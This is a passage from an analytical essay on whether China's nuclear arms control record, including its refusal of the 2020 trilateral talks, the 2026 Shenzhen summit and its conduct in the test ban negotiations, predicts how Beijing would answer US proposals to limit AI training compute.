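The fraction is about 1.12. An analyst who first thought the two Chinas equally likely should now put the odds of hostility at 1.12 to 1, which raises its probability from 50 to 53 percent. If the open China would have refused with a probability of only 0.4, the fraction would be 0.95 ÷ 0.4, or about 2.4, and the same analyst should raise the probability of hostility to 70 percent.

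| Belief in hostility before the refusal | After it, if an open China refuses with probability 0.85 | After it, if an open China refuses with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27% | 44% |
| 50% | 53% | 70% |
| 75% | 77% | 88% |

The result depends almost entirely on the probability that a China open to limits would still have refused the talks. The case for 0.85 is that Washington never spelled out a fair limit, and that even Britain and France, which also have small arsenals, were reluctant to enter such talks. The case for 0.4 is that attending a meeting commits a country to very little. An open China could have come to Vienna to complain about missile defense and propose no first use, then left without signing anything.

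The choice also depends on what counts as the refusal. If it means only the trilateral negotiation, 0.85 seems about right. If it also includes China's failure to take up Ford's invitation to bilateral talks, which carried no cap, 0.4 becomes easier to defend. But the figure for a hostile China should probably fall too, because a hostile government might attend talks to look reasonable. With 0.8 for a hostile China and 0.4 for a non-hostile one, the refusal would double the odds of hostility.

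Applying the rule again each time a spokesman repeated the answer would be a mistake. Five independent refusals at 2.4 to 1 would multiply the odds by about 75, but the refusals of 2019 and 2020 were not independent, because they all came from one government following one policy. Analysts also had every reason to expect a refusal, so they learned little from it. Acceptance would have been very informative, because on the original numbers the open China was three times as likely to accept as the hostile one (0.15 against 0.05).

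### From warheads to training runs

Even an analyst who concludes that China is 70 percent likely to be hostile to nuclear limits still has to work out what that implies for AI. Suppose a China hostile to nuclear limits would refuse an equal ceiling on training compute with probability 0.9, and a China open to them would refuse with probability 0.4. If the analyst starts from even odds between the two, the chance that China refuses the ceiling is 65 percent before the analyst considers its 2020 refusal of nuclear talks. Afterwards it is 66 percent on the weaker reading of that evidence and 75 percent on the stronger one.

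If attitudes to the two technologies are only loosely connected, the effect nearly disappears. With 0.7 and 0.5 in place of 0.9 and 0.4, the chance of refusal rises from 60 percent to 61 or 64 percent. The 2020 episode therefore changes the AI forecast substantially only if both an open China would probably have joined the talks and Chinese attitudes to warheads carry over strongly to AI.

McGuire needs that connection to be strong, but he weakens it by calling nuclear weapons probably "a class of one". If they are that unusual, China's behaviour in nuclear talks should also be a poor guide to its behaviour on AI. He could reply that distrust carries over even where particular bargains do not, which is possible but needs evidence from outside the nuclear field.

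### Same leader, different ministries

The best reply to this view is that the same people will decide how China responds on AI. Xi Jinping ruled China in 2020 and still does, and the military, which hides its warheads, will have a say in who may inspect its computers. Officials facing an unfamiliar technology are also likely to rely on their experience of past negotiations. If so, McGuire could be right that Beijing would treat AI limits as arms control, despite the differences between the technologies.

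The shared leader is the strongest part of this argument, because the ministries overlap less than it implies. According to the Asia Society analysis, the arms control side of the Foreign Ministry handles some AI issues. But the ministry's department for North America and Oceania, not the arms control department that Fu Cong headed in 2020, led the Chinese delegation to the 2024 AI talks in Geneva. The ministry also lacks the rank and technical capacity to direct the bodies that manage Chinese AI, including the state planning commission, the cyberspace regulator and the PLA.

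Having more ministries take part may not make Beijing more receptive to limits, since planners who want more data centres might dislike a compute ceiling even more than arms controllers would. With so many bodies involved, Beijing may also find it easier to agree to a general dialogue than to precise terms.

China's nuclear secrecy carries over to AI only in part, since Chinese companies publish most of their models. But a published model does not show how many chips a company owns or how the military uses them, and inspectors would want to know both.

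Asia Society suggests that the department each government chooses for the new dialogue will show how it understands the problem. If Beijing gave the talks to its arms control department, its refusal of nuclear talks would be stronger evidence of how it would respond to US offers on AI.

### What Chinese scholars make of the comparison

When Chinese scholars compare AI talks with nuclear arms control, they often do so to argue against the comparison. In a 2024 interview that Geopolitechs translated, the political scientist Zheng Yongnian discussed Henry Kissinger's comparison of US-China AI talks to the nuclear negotiations of the Cold War. Zheng called those negotiations a cautious "cold peace" and hoped the AI talks would not become a new version of them. He said that nuclear weapons mostly deter and stay remote from daily life, whereas people use AI every day and it spreads too easily for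 either country to shut out the other's. He also thought China had a significant chance of surpassing the United States, which would be a reason to dislike a permanent ceiling.

Su and Jia reject the analogy more thoroughly, but one of their reasons supports the reply. They warn that nuclear-style controls on AI could remind countries of the restrictions the NPT placed on latecomers, and so encourage them to race ahead before new rules take hold. If so, an American proposal that resembled nuclear arms control could revive resentment of the NPT even though AI is a different technology. They also observe that people sometimes choose a historical analogy because it supports a policy they already want, and accuse American hawks of doing this with the Cold War. The same caution applies to Chinese writers who find the analogy inconvenient.

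Other Chinese experts build on nuclear precedents. Sun, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, suggests extending the 2024 pledge on human control to other strategic weapons. Fu Ying, a former vice minister, began leading unofficial talks with Americans on military AI in October 2019, while Beijing was refusing trilateral nuclear talks. According to the South China Morning Post, the unofficial talks covered targets that should be off limits to AI weapons. They were not binding, but they show that influential Chinese figures could discuss limits on military AI while their government rejected nuclear negotiations.

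These are all scholars or former officials. Serving officials tend to group AI with different issues. Defence Minister Dong Jun called in September 2026 for security dialogues on "artificial intelligence, outer space and the deep sea", as quoted in Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight*. This grouping fits the 2025 white paper and part of McGuire's claim, but it doesn't show that Beijing would respond to an AI proposal as it responded to Billingslea.

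### Predictions for the four offers

People who hold this view can still predict China's responses, but they have to reason from AI itself. On this view, China will probably accept the incident channel, because an accident could hurt China whoever caused it. It will probably also accept an exchange of testing practice, though this is somewhat less certain, because both sides will guard methods that have other uses and neither yet has an agency with both the expertise and the authority to run one.

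People who hold this view also expect China to refuse the inspected freeze. They think the commercial cost and the speed of the technology are reason enough, regardless of China's refusal of nuclear talks in 2020. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, writes that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place.

The odds of acceptance are most uncertain for the equal ceiling. The chance to catch up would appeal to Beijing, but the commercial cost and doubts about American enforcement would deter it, and nobody can say in advance how it would weigh these. A forecaster who relied on the nuclear record might put the chance of acceptance at 5 percent, while one who discounted that record might reasonably choose anything from 20 to 60 percent. That range is wide because recent AI diplomacy has mostly produced talks about risk, which are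 weak evidence of whether China would accept limits on training.

Such cautious odds are hard to prove wrong with a single Chinese response, so a series of responses would be a better test. If China kept accepting talks on AI while refusing all numerical limits and inspections, as it did on nuclear weapons in 2020, the nuclear case would be a better guide than this view allows.

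## Was the size gap the real reason? China's nuclear diplomacy since 2020

In 2020 Fu Cong said China refused trilateral talks mainly because of the size of the American arsenal. If that was the real reason, Beijing's position should have softened since then, because China has almost doubled its stockpile while the American one has shrunk slightly. McGuire's reading predicts no softening on limits, however many warheads China builds. If the refusal depended on the terms of the offer, China's answers should have changed with Washington's proposals and behavior, regardless of warhead counts.

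### How far the gap has closed

The table compares stockpiles, which leave out retired warheads. The 2020 figures come from Kile and Kristensen's table in SIPRI's yearbook, and the 2026 figures come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the latest edition. The last column uses the Pentagon's projection that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 and assumes the other two stockpiles stay the same.

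| | January 2020 | January 2026 | 2030, if China has 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 320 | 620 | 1,000 |
| United States | 3,800 | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| Russia | 4,315 | 4,400 | 4,400 |
| US-China ratio | 11.9 to 1 | 6.0 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |
| Russia-China ratio | 13.5 to 1 | 7.1 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| American lead in warheads | 3,480 | 3,080 | 2,700 |

News reports often give a wider gap. National Herald's *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges*, for example, compares China's roughly 600 warheads with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Those totals (5,042 and 5,420 by SIPRI's count) include warheads awaiting dismantlement, and using them makes the American advantage about 8 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

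The ratio of American to Chinese warheads has halved since 2020, but the American lead has fallen by only 400 warheads, or about 11 percent. Anyone who thinks the gap explains China's behavior therefore has to specify which measure matters. China's ability to survive a surprise attack depends more on how many of its own warheads would be left than on either measure. If an attack destroyed nine in ten, about 32 would have been left in 2020 and 62 would be left now, so China is safer than it was even though the United States is still far ahead.

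The size gap varies greatly depending on what is counted. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. But they think China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage and has deployed perhaps 34, while the United States has deployed 1,770, or 52 times as many.

The projection that China will have 1,000 warheads by 2030 is also less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's latest report, released in December 2025, said Chinese warhead production had slowed. SIPRI's estimate for China rose by only 20 warheads during 2025, and China would have to add about 76 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030. Korda still finds the projection increasingly plausible, though he notes that China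 cannot yet produce plutonium in large quantities. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have only about a quarter as many as the United States or Russia, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

### One statement and one meeting, 2022–2024

In January 2022 China joined the United States, Russia, Britain and France in affirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. Feng calls the five-power statement the closest China has come to a multilateral agreement on strategic risks, but it did not oblige anyone to cut weapons or admit inspectors. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later, and the five have not agreed on risk reduction since.

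American and Chinese officials met in November 2023 for what Beijing called "consultations" on arms control and non-proliferation, the first such talks in nearly five years. The Americans asked for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for steps to reduce the risk of war. The meeting reportedly achieved little, according to ECFR, but China took part in roughly the kind of bilateral discussion that Ford had proposed in December 2019.

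China did not return to the talks, and in July 2024 it suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. A Chinese official said that Washington had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" that the consultations needed. China's arsenal was growing throughout this period, so the size gap cannot explain why Beijing agreed to talk and then stopped. The official reason had nothing to do with warheads, but it could have been a pretext, since the Americans were asking for information that China did not want to give and the arms sales gave it a respectable reason to stop.

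Feng calls linking separate disputes a classic Chinese tactic that the West finds hard to deal with. But Washington did much the same when it broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia has in turn made further progress on nuclear risk depend on a change in American support for Ukraine, according to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Suspending arms control talks over another dispute is fairly ordinary for a nuclear power, so it is poor evidence that China objects to arms control itself.

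### The refusals of 2025

Trump revived the idea of three-way "denuclearisation" in 2025, and Beijing turned him down in August and again in November. By then China's stockpile had about doubled since the Vienna talks, which roughly halved the ratio between the arsenals, but that was not enough to change Beijing's answer.

That November, Russia and China also discussed missile defense and strategic stability. The Russian Defense Ministry said the two sides had jointly analyzed the sources of strategic risk and were satisfied with the quality of their dialogue, according to VTC News, a Vietnamese outlet. China and Russia also have an agreement to notify each other before launching certain missiles. China has no such agreement with the United States, and the Pentagon reported in December that Beijing had "no appetite" for one.

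This fits poorly with the size explanation, because Russia has more warheads than the United States, yet China gives Russia a risk-reduction measure that it withholds from the United States. China's relations with the two governments explain the difference much better than the sizes of their arsenals do. The example also counts against the idea that Chinese secrecy rules out such measures altogether. It is weaker evidence about limits, though, because China has not agreed with Russia to cap its warheads either.

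China voluntarily notified the United States and other countries before it fired long-range missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, according to ECFR. Beijing seems to see some value in notification but prefers to decide each time whether to give it.

In its official position, the white paper of November 2025, China acknowledged an interest in reducing nuclear risks. But its main suggestion, ECFR reports, was again a shared no-first-use pledge, which would require nothing new of China.

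### After New START

New START expired in February 2026. Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep respecting its central limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that included China. This account comes from the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), by the association's head, Daryl Kimball.

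The expiry changed China's situation more than its own build-up did that year. As Zhao noted in 2020, China benefited from limits on American forces without accepting any itself. The end of those limits gave Beijing a new reason to want a treaty, and on a structural account, it might then have started bargaining for one. Instead, Chinese speakers told the others to resume disarming. In May, Major General Meng Xiangqing of the PLA's National Defense University told a security conference in Singapore that the two largest nuclear powers had entered a vacuum with "no treaties, no verification and no dialog". He said the country with the largest arsenal should restart the disarmament process (Beijing Bulletin, *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue*, 2026). That same month, China refused to discuss its own warhead numbers with Trump.

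Two Chinese officials repeated the demand on 16 October, five weeks before the Shenzhen summit. Asked about Trump's claim to be talking to Russia and China about denuclearisation, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the United States should first meet its special responsibility for disarmament, China Radio International's Korean service reported. At the United Nations, disarmament ambassador Li Chijiang called for "drastic and substantive reductions" by the state with the largest nuclear arsenal, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026).

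Li plainly meant the United States, but Russia has the largest arsenal on SIPRI's figures, whether one counts deployed warheads, the stockpile or the total. A government concerned purely with numbers would have called on both countries, or on Russia first. Beijing cares about American warheads in particular, presumably because it thinks they are the most likely to be used against it. The size gap may still matter a great deal to China, but only as part of its hostile relationship with the United States.

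### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way summit on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. They talked for 70 to 90 minutes, depending on the report, and covered Ukraine, the Middle East and the Korean peninsula as well as nuclear weapons.

Trump had insisted that denuclearisation be on the agenda, though NTI said the day before that it was unclear what he meant by the word. He opened by saying that the three countries were uniquely placed to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons on Earth. Xi called for the complete prohibition and eventual destruction of nuclear weapons, which is standing Chinese policy. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that he left out the usual condition, that the United States and Russia must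 make deep cuts before China will engage in arms control. The omission is weak evidence of a change in policy, because Xi was hosting and had good reason not to lecture his guests, and Mao had stated the condition only a month earlier.

Kang reports that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers. This is more surprising than the omission, because anyone who held the strict view that China rejects arms control and dislikes even hotlines would not have expected Xi to propose one.

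The resulting declaration has four short points (full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The first three deal with United Nations reform, refined petroleum supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders repeated the sentence about nuclear war and agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

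They did not say when, where or how often the dialogue would take place, or who would take part. They mentioned no warhead numbers, limits or inspections, and left out Xi's crisis mechanism. The second subject, proliferation, mostly concerns other countries' weapons, so half of the agenda requires no change to the three countries' own arsenals. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

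The same newspaper quoted Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi as saying that the three countries would continue to coordinate at the working level. No government had announced a first meeting of the nuclear dialogue by the time Arms Control Today, the Arms Control Association's magazine, covered the summit in its December issue. Kimball wrote in that issue that no negotiations were under way in any format.

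### The offer Trump described

Trump also told Fox News that morning that China was building nuclear weapons "hot and heavy" and that he would love it to stop. By his account, China replied that it would stop if the United States reduced its arsenal by 2,000 weapons, which he said would be hard for him to do.

If Beijing did say this, it matters more than anything in the declaration. In 2020 Fu demanded that the United States come down to China's level, which on today's figures would mean scrapping 3,080 warheads. A cut of 2,000 from the stockpile would leave the United States with 1,700 warheads to China's 620, an advantage of 2.7 to 1. China would be offering to freeze its arsenal while still well behind, in return for a large American cut. That would support the structural view, since China would have relaxed its terms as the gap narrowed. It would also be hard to reconcile with a rejection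 of arms control in principle.

The supposed offer would be much weaker if the 2,000 included the 1,342 retired US warheads awaiting dismantlement. Washington would then have to take only 658 from its usable stockpile and would keep an advantage of 4.9 to 1. Nobody has said which count the offer used, or how either side would verify the result.

There are good reasons to doubt that Beijing made the offer. No Chinese official has confirmed it, and Beijing contradicted a similar claim by Trump in 2019. In the Fox interview, Trump gave warhead counts of about 4,000 for the United States, 3,800 for Russia and 400 to 500 for China, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump, Putin and Xi conclude historic trilateral talks in China*. SIPRI's estimates differ for all three countries and put Russia ahead of the United States. Trump may have been paraphrasing China's usual demand for deep American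 cuts and adding a number himself. Washington could easily find out by asking Beijing to put the offer in writing.

### Breakthrough, groundwork or bargaining chip?

Kimball calls the summit a missed opportunity. He points out that the five-power statement of 2022 went further by expressing a wish to make progress on disarmament, and that the P5 process has produced no tangible results since it began in 2010. On his account, China agreed in Shenzhen to something it had been doing for sixteen years.

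An analysis in Responsible Statecraft, which Lebanon24 summarised in Arabic, finds more that is new, because China had agreed to discuss nuclear risks in a dedicated three-way format after years of rejecting three-way arms control negotiations. The two accounts are compatible, since nuclear risks were an old subject being discussed in a new format. The P5 process also includes Britain and France, so China is not the only country there with a small arsenal. The analysis still calls the summit more symbolic than substantive, and says that dates for talks and regularly tested emergency channels would change that.

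ECFR sees the declaration as a modest political foundation and suggests adding a three-way agreement to give notice of missile launches and a Chinese counterpart to the round-the-clock risk-reduction centres in the United States and Russia. Kimball goes further and wants all five powers to freeze the size of their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers. China might accept a freeze on launchers, where its numbers are close to the others'. A freeze on stockpiles would hold China at a sixth of the American level, and nothing since 2020 suggests that it would agree to that.

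Feng, writing as the summit opened, thought Trump's enthusiasm helped Xi. He argued that Beijing uses the promise of dialogue, and the threat to walk out, to win concessions on other subjects. Trump had still not approved a $14 billion package of arms for Taiwan, which Congress first cleared in January. Feng expected a longer delay if Trump wanted Xi to come to the G20 summit in Miami in December. The delay is consistent with Feng's theory, but it doesn't show that China traded its attendance for the delay, and Trump had other reasons to avoid a quarrel with Xi.

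### Why did China come?

The narrowing gap does not explain the timing well. China refused three-way talks in November 2025 and met with the United States and Russia in November 2026. By SIPRI's figures for the start of each year, the American advantage was 6.2 to 1 in 2025 and 6.0 to 1 in 2026. China had kept refusing while the ratio halved over the previous five years, then changed its answer in a year when the ratio hardly moved. It may have been waiting for some threshold, but no Chinese official has named one, and Mao and Li were still citing American responsibility a month before the summit.

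The agenda had changed much more. In 2020 Billingslea wanted a negotiation that would cover every warhead and reverse China's build-up. In Shenzhen the leaders promised only to talk about risk, and Fu had already said in 2020 that China was willing to do that in other forums. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Newsweek beforehand that Beijing might feel less pressure because the White House did not expect a deal. An undemanding agenda was probably necessary, but it cannot have been enough, because Ford's invitation in 2019 was also undemanding and China did not answer it.

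The prestige of hosting mattered too. A photograph from Vienna had shown empty Chinese seats, but in Shenzhen Xi was photographed at the centre. State-backed newspapers gave China much of the credit for bringing the three leaders together, as HeadTopics' *Xi, Trump and Putin Hold First Trilateral Summit in Shenzhen* recounts. China was already hosting APEC, so the meeting required little of Xi, and he would have found it hard to exclude nuclear weapons once Trump had insisted on them. Prestige explains the summit better than it explains the promise of further dialogue, since the leaders could have issued a declaration without that promise.

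Better relations with Washington fit the sequence of events best. China suspended talks in 2024 over Taiwan, then came to the Shenzhen summit in a year when Trump held back arms for Taiwan and met Xi three times. The two governments also extended their trade truce in the month of the summit. But relations and the softer agenda improved together, so one summit is not enough evidence to separate their effects.

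Changes in China's own forces may also have made it more interested in a crisis channel. The Pentagon believes that China is building the ability to launch its missiles on warning, before an enemy's first strike lands. China's satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. A country that may have only minutes to decide is in more danger from a false alarm, so a crisis channel is more useful to it. This would fit Wu's expectation that a larger Chinese arsenal would strain the old suspicion of risk-reduction measures. It would also mean that the build-up had made China more interested in hotlines but no more willing to accept a cap.

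The evidence from these six years weakens the structural view but does not refute it. Its supporters can fairly say that 6 to 1 is still a large gap and that nobody offered China an equal ceiling. But the ratio alone cannot explain Beijing's conduct, which varied with Taiwan, the agenda and which country was asking. McGuire's forecast on limits has held, since China accepted none, but so have almost all the others. Every view allowed for a dialogue that restricts nothing, so China's agreement to one does little to distinguish between them. The view that the terms mattered gains the most support, although Washington's more courteous approach has so far produced only a promise to talk. The view that AI is a different case makes no prediction about nuclear diplomacy, so this record does not test it.

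Later events could separate the explanations more clearly.

| Explanation for Shenzhen | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The gap had narrowed | China asks for smaller American cuts as its stockpile nears 1,000 | Its conditions stay the same at 1,000 |
| Xi wanted the prestige of hosting | China loses interest once the meetings move abroad | Its arms control officials attend routine meetings elsewhere |
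| The agenda was soft | China leaves when Washington raises warhead numbers | It stays and discusses numbers |
| Relations had improved | China suspends the dialogue after a quarrel over something else | The dialogue survives such a quarrel |

The Taiwan arms package could be the first of these tests. If Trump approves it and China still sends officials to a nuclear meeting, Beijing will have kept arms control separate from the Taiwan dispute, which it did not do in 2024.

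## The arms control limits China has accepted, and how it kept them

American officials from both parties have doubted that China would ever agree to limit its own forces. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, quotes two of them. Frank Klotz, who held a senior nuclear post under Obama, said China "does not appear the least bit interested" in formal talks on the subject. Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon official in the first Trump administration, said much the same about risk reduction. China has done little since 2020 to contradict them, but its earlier record partly does. In 1996 China signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, although it had carried out only 45 and the United States more than 1,000.

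### The main cases

| Measure | China's answer | Cost to China |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Refused | Would have hindered its first bomb |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Refused, then joined in 1992 | Restricted its nuclear exports, not its arsenal |
| Missile export pledges, 1988 to 2000 | Accepted in stages | Lost sales and influence in South Asia and the Middle East |
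| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed 1993, ratified 1997 | Gave up chemical weapons and admitted inspectors |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Signed 1996, not ratified | Could no longer test new warhead designs |
| Ban on producing material for nuclear weapons | Supports a treaty, but delayed the talks | Would cap the size of its arsenal |
| End to new nuclear trade with Iran, 1997 | Accepted | Lost a customer |
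| US-China agreement not to target each other, 1998 | Accepted | Almost nothing |
| China-Russia launch notification, 2009 | Accepted, renewed in 2020 | Gives notice of some launches |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Joined in July 2020 | Must review arms exports, but makes the judgement itself |
| Launch notification with the United States | No agreement | Would give notice of some launches |
| Trilateral nuclear talks, 2019–2020 | Refused | Unclear, because Washington named no limit |

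Only two of the agreements China accepted, the chemical weapons and test ban treaties, restrict its own weapons. The NPT recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state, so joining limited its nuclear exports but did not require it to give up any warheads. The 1998 pledge by China and the United States not to target each other restricted neither side, because a crew can give a missile new targets within minutes and outsiders cannot check whether it has.

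The two agreements from 2020 show that Beijing was still willing to accept some arms control that year, though neither required much of it. It joined the Arms Trade Treaty two days before Fu Cong's July briefing, a year after Trump had withdrawn US support for the treaty. In December, two months after Geng Shuang said China would "never" join trilateral talks, it renewed its launch notification agreement with Russia for ten years.

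China's delay of the proposed ban on producing weapons material is the most revealing, because the ban would limit how many warheads China could build, which none of the agreements it has accepted does. Rust notes that China supports the idea. But according to Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, around 2000 China blocked progress at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva until the United States agreed to negotiate on weapons in space. China is also the only one of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states that has not declared a halt to production.

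### What the test ban cost

*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) confirms Wu's count of 45 Chinese tests. Wu's figure of 1,050 for the United States is close to the US Energy Department's 1,054, which includes 24 joint tests with Britain.

The test ban China accepted was closer to a freeze than to an equal ceiling. Wu says it locked China's programme in at a low technical level, particularly in warhead reliability and the design of new warheads. Each country kept what it had already learned from testing, and the Americans had learned much more. They could also replace some testing with supercomputer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction.

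China's acceptance of the test ban is a problem for both the structural view and McGuire's, since both would have predicted a refusal. The best defence of the structural view is that the ban restricted the quality of China's weapons but not their number. China's stockpile has since grown to about 620 warheads without any announced test.

### How China bargained

The test ban negotiations ran from January 1994 to the summer of 1996. *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* (Johnson 2013) records that the United States, Russia and France had all suspended testing by 1992, but China continued to test once or twice a year during the talks. Rebecca Johnson had earlier campaigned against testing for Greenpeace, but she reported on the talks from Geneva throughout and interviewed the chief American and Chinese negotiators.

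The first dispute was over what counted as a test. Washington and London wanted to keep the right to conduct explosions with a nuclear yield equal to a few pounds of TNT. According to the Acronym Institute, China feared that it lacked the technology to do the same, so self-interest led it to demand a ban on any weapon test that released nuclear energy. It rejected the American proposal to treat four pounds as zero, while Russia and France wanted a higher threshold than the Americans did. President Bill Clinton broke the deadlock in August 1995 by committing the United States to a ban with no permitted yield.

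China also asked for a no-first-use pledge in the treaty and an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as blasting for construction, but got neither. It dropped its demand for the exemption in June 1996 in return for a chance to raise the subject at a review conference to be held ten years after the treaty took effect.

The hardest bargaining, which *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) follows closely, was over inspections. A member that suspected a secret test could request an inspection of the site, and an Executive Council of 51 members would decide. The chairman's draft of May 1996 required a simple majority, or 26 votes if everyone voted. China wanted two-thirds, or 34 votes, because it feared that the United States and its allies would outnumber it. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, said that China could not sign the treaty as drafted. He then proposed three-fifths, after checking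 that Britain, France and Russia would accept it. The Americans had insisted that nobody reopen the text, but they did not want China to follow India out of the agreement. The two sides settled on 30 votes, the only substantive change to the final draft. This reduced the number of members needed to block an inspection by withholding their votes from 26 to 22.

China mostly lost the argument over what evidence could trigger an inspection. The United States wanted to use its own satellites and other intelligence as well as the treaty's monitoring network. China refused, and Sha accused Washington of acting as a "world police". He had some reason for suspicion, because in 1993 American intelligence had wrongly suspected a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The final text allows states to use national intelligence if they gather it in line with international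 law, a condition that negotiators took to exclude spying.

China also lost on timing. It had proposed allowing up to three weeks to consider an inspection request and at most 45 days for the inspection. Under the treaty, inspectors should arrive within about a week and can stay for 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 more. A country may still shield sensitive sites that have nothing to do with testing.

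A government that rejects inspection in principle would be unlikely to bargain over four votes. Sha answered the numbers in a draft with his own. Nobody could do that in 2020, because Billingslea offered no numbers. Sha's bargaining is good evidence that the terms of an offer can matter to Beijing. It is weaker evidence that China would admit inspectors in practice, because no inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force.

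### The clause that keeps the treaty out of force

China's other firm demand was that every state capable of testing join before the treaty took full effect. According to CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford summary of a report by the Chinese arms control expert Zou Yunhua, this meant the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan. The final text requires all 44 countries it names to ratify.

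India had already said that it would not sign. *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, an opinion piece in The Strategist, blames China's "stubbornness" more than India for the result. But Britain and Russia also wanted the strict clause, and China had an obvious reason to want its neighbour India included. China also gave up announced testing straight away, without waiting for the clause to be met. These facts count against the suspicion that China signed because it knew the treaty would not bind it until much later, if ever.

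### Why China stopped testing

China announced in June 1996 that it would conduct one more nuclear test and then begin a moratorium on testing by the end of September. Canada welcomed the decision at the Conference on Disarmament (1996) and asked China to skip the last test. China carried it out anyway on 29 July, started the moratorium the next day, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September.

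Zou writes that China adopted the moratorium so that other countries would trust it to sign on time, and to show that it was adapting to a worldwide trend towards cooperation. She adds that Beijing's priority was economic development, which needed peace, and that China already had an effective force for self-defence. This last reason may be the most important. It is compatible with Wu's claim that the ban held China at a low level, because a country that wants only to retaliate can manage with older designs. China seems to have used the two and a half years of talks to finish the tests it most needed.

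Outside pressure also influenced China. A former Chinese negotiator recalled in China Daily (2014) that the United States had "exerted great pressure" on China during the talks. Scholars disagree about how that pressure worked.

Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, distinguished in a 1996 article between learning, in which leaders come to want different things, and adaptation, in which they pursue the same aims by new means. He found mostly adaptation in China's arms control policy up to then. His later book, *Social States*, followed Chinese officials in four international bodies, including the test ban talks, to see whether they copied others as newcomers, conformed to win approval and avoid criticism, or were persuaded. He concluded that China accepted more commitments that constrained it as its contact with these bodies grew. He explains the test ban mainly by the second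 process, arguing that China signed to protect its image, without a material reward. Olson (2012), in a review also titled *Social States*, notes that Johnston accepts that side payments matter in some other cases.

*Coercive Engagement*, a chapter on American policy towards China, agrees that Washington offered no side payments and made no material threats over the test ban, but disputes that China had absorbed new values. China had called for the abolition of nuclear weapons for decades, so the United States and its allies could hold it to its word, and refusing the ban would have made it look hypocritical. The chapter calls this "rhetorical entrapment".

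These accounts are hard to separate, because a diplomat who fears looking hypocritical and one who wants approval will both vote for the treaty. The closest thing to an inside view concerns a related decision, whether to extend the NPT permanently in 1995. In *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann 2016), Sha said that when he reached New York he found Beijing had decided to back an extension of only 25 years. He got the decision reversed, arguing that many developing countries were sponsoring the permanent extension and that opposing them would be politically wrong. He also said that a 25-year limit would encourage other countries to prepare their own weapons, and that the sponsors already had a majority, so China could not change the outcome.

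Two of those arguments are about China's standing or the futility of resisting, and one is about its security. Sha gave this account twenty years later, presents himself as its hero, and misdates China's entry into the NPT by a year. Permanent extension also suited China, since the treaty recognises its arsenal. But his account suggests that Beijing's position was less settled than it looked from outside, and that the views of developing countries mattered to Beijing.

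### Why neither country has ratified

The US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in October 1999. Medeiros cites a Chinese scholar, Fan Jishe, who blamed the defeat on party politics and the Clinton administration's poor preparation more than on any American plan to build better bombs. China sent the treaty to its own legislature, which has never voted on it.

A commentary published by The BRICS Post gives China's usual explanation for not ratifying the test ban treaty, which is that it would "definitely follow" if the United States ratified. This is untested but plausible, because China would lose its excuse and face the same pressure as in 1996. But Chinese ratification alone would not bring the treaty into force while India, Pakistan and North Korea remain outside, so Beijing could ratify now, gain some credit and still face no inspectors. It has not done so, which suggests it wants to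 be free to test again if Washington does, or to keep ratification as something to trade.

If Chinese leaders had come to value the test ban for its own sake, they would have had little reason to wait for the Americans to ratify it. Their conduct fits concern for reputation better, since China stopped the explosions everyone could see but did not ratify the treaty, which the United States had not ratified either.

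### What American pressure achieved on exports

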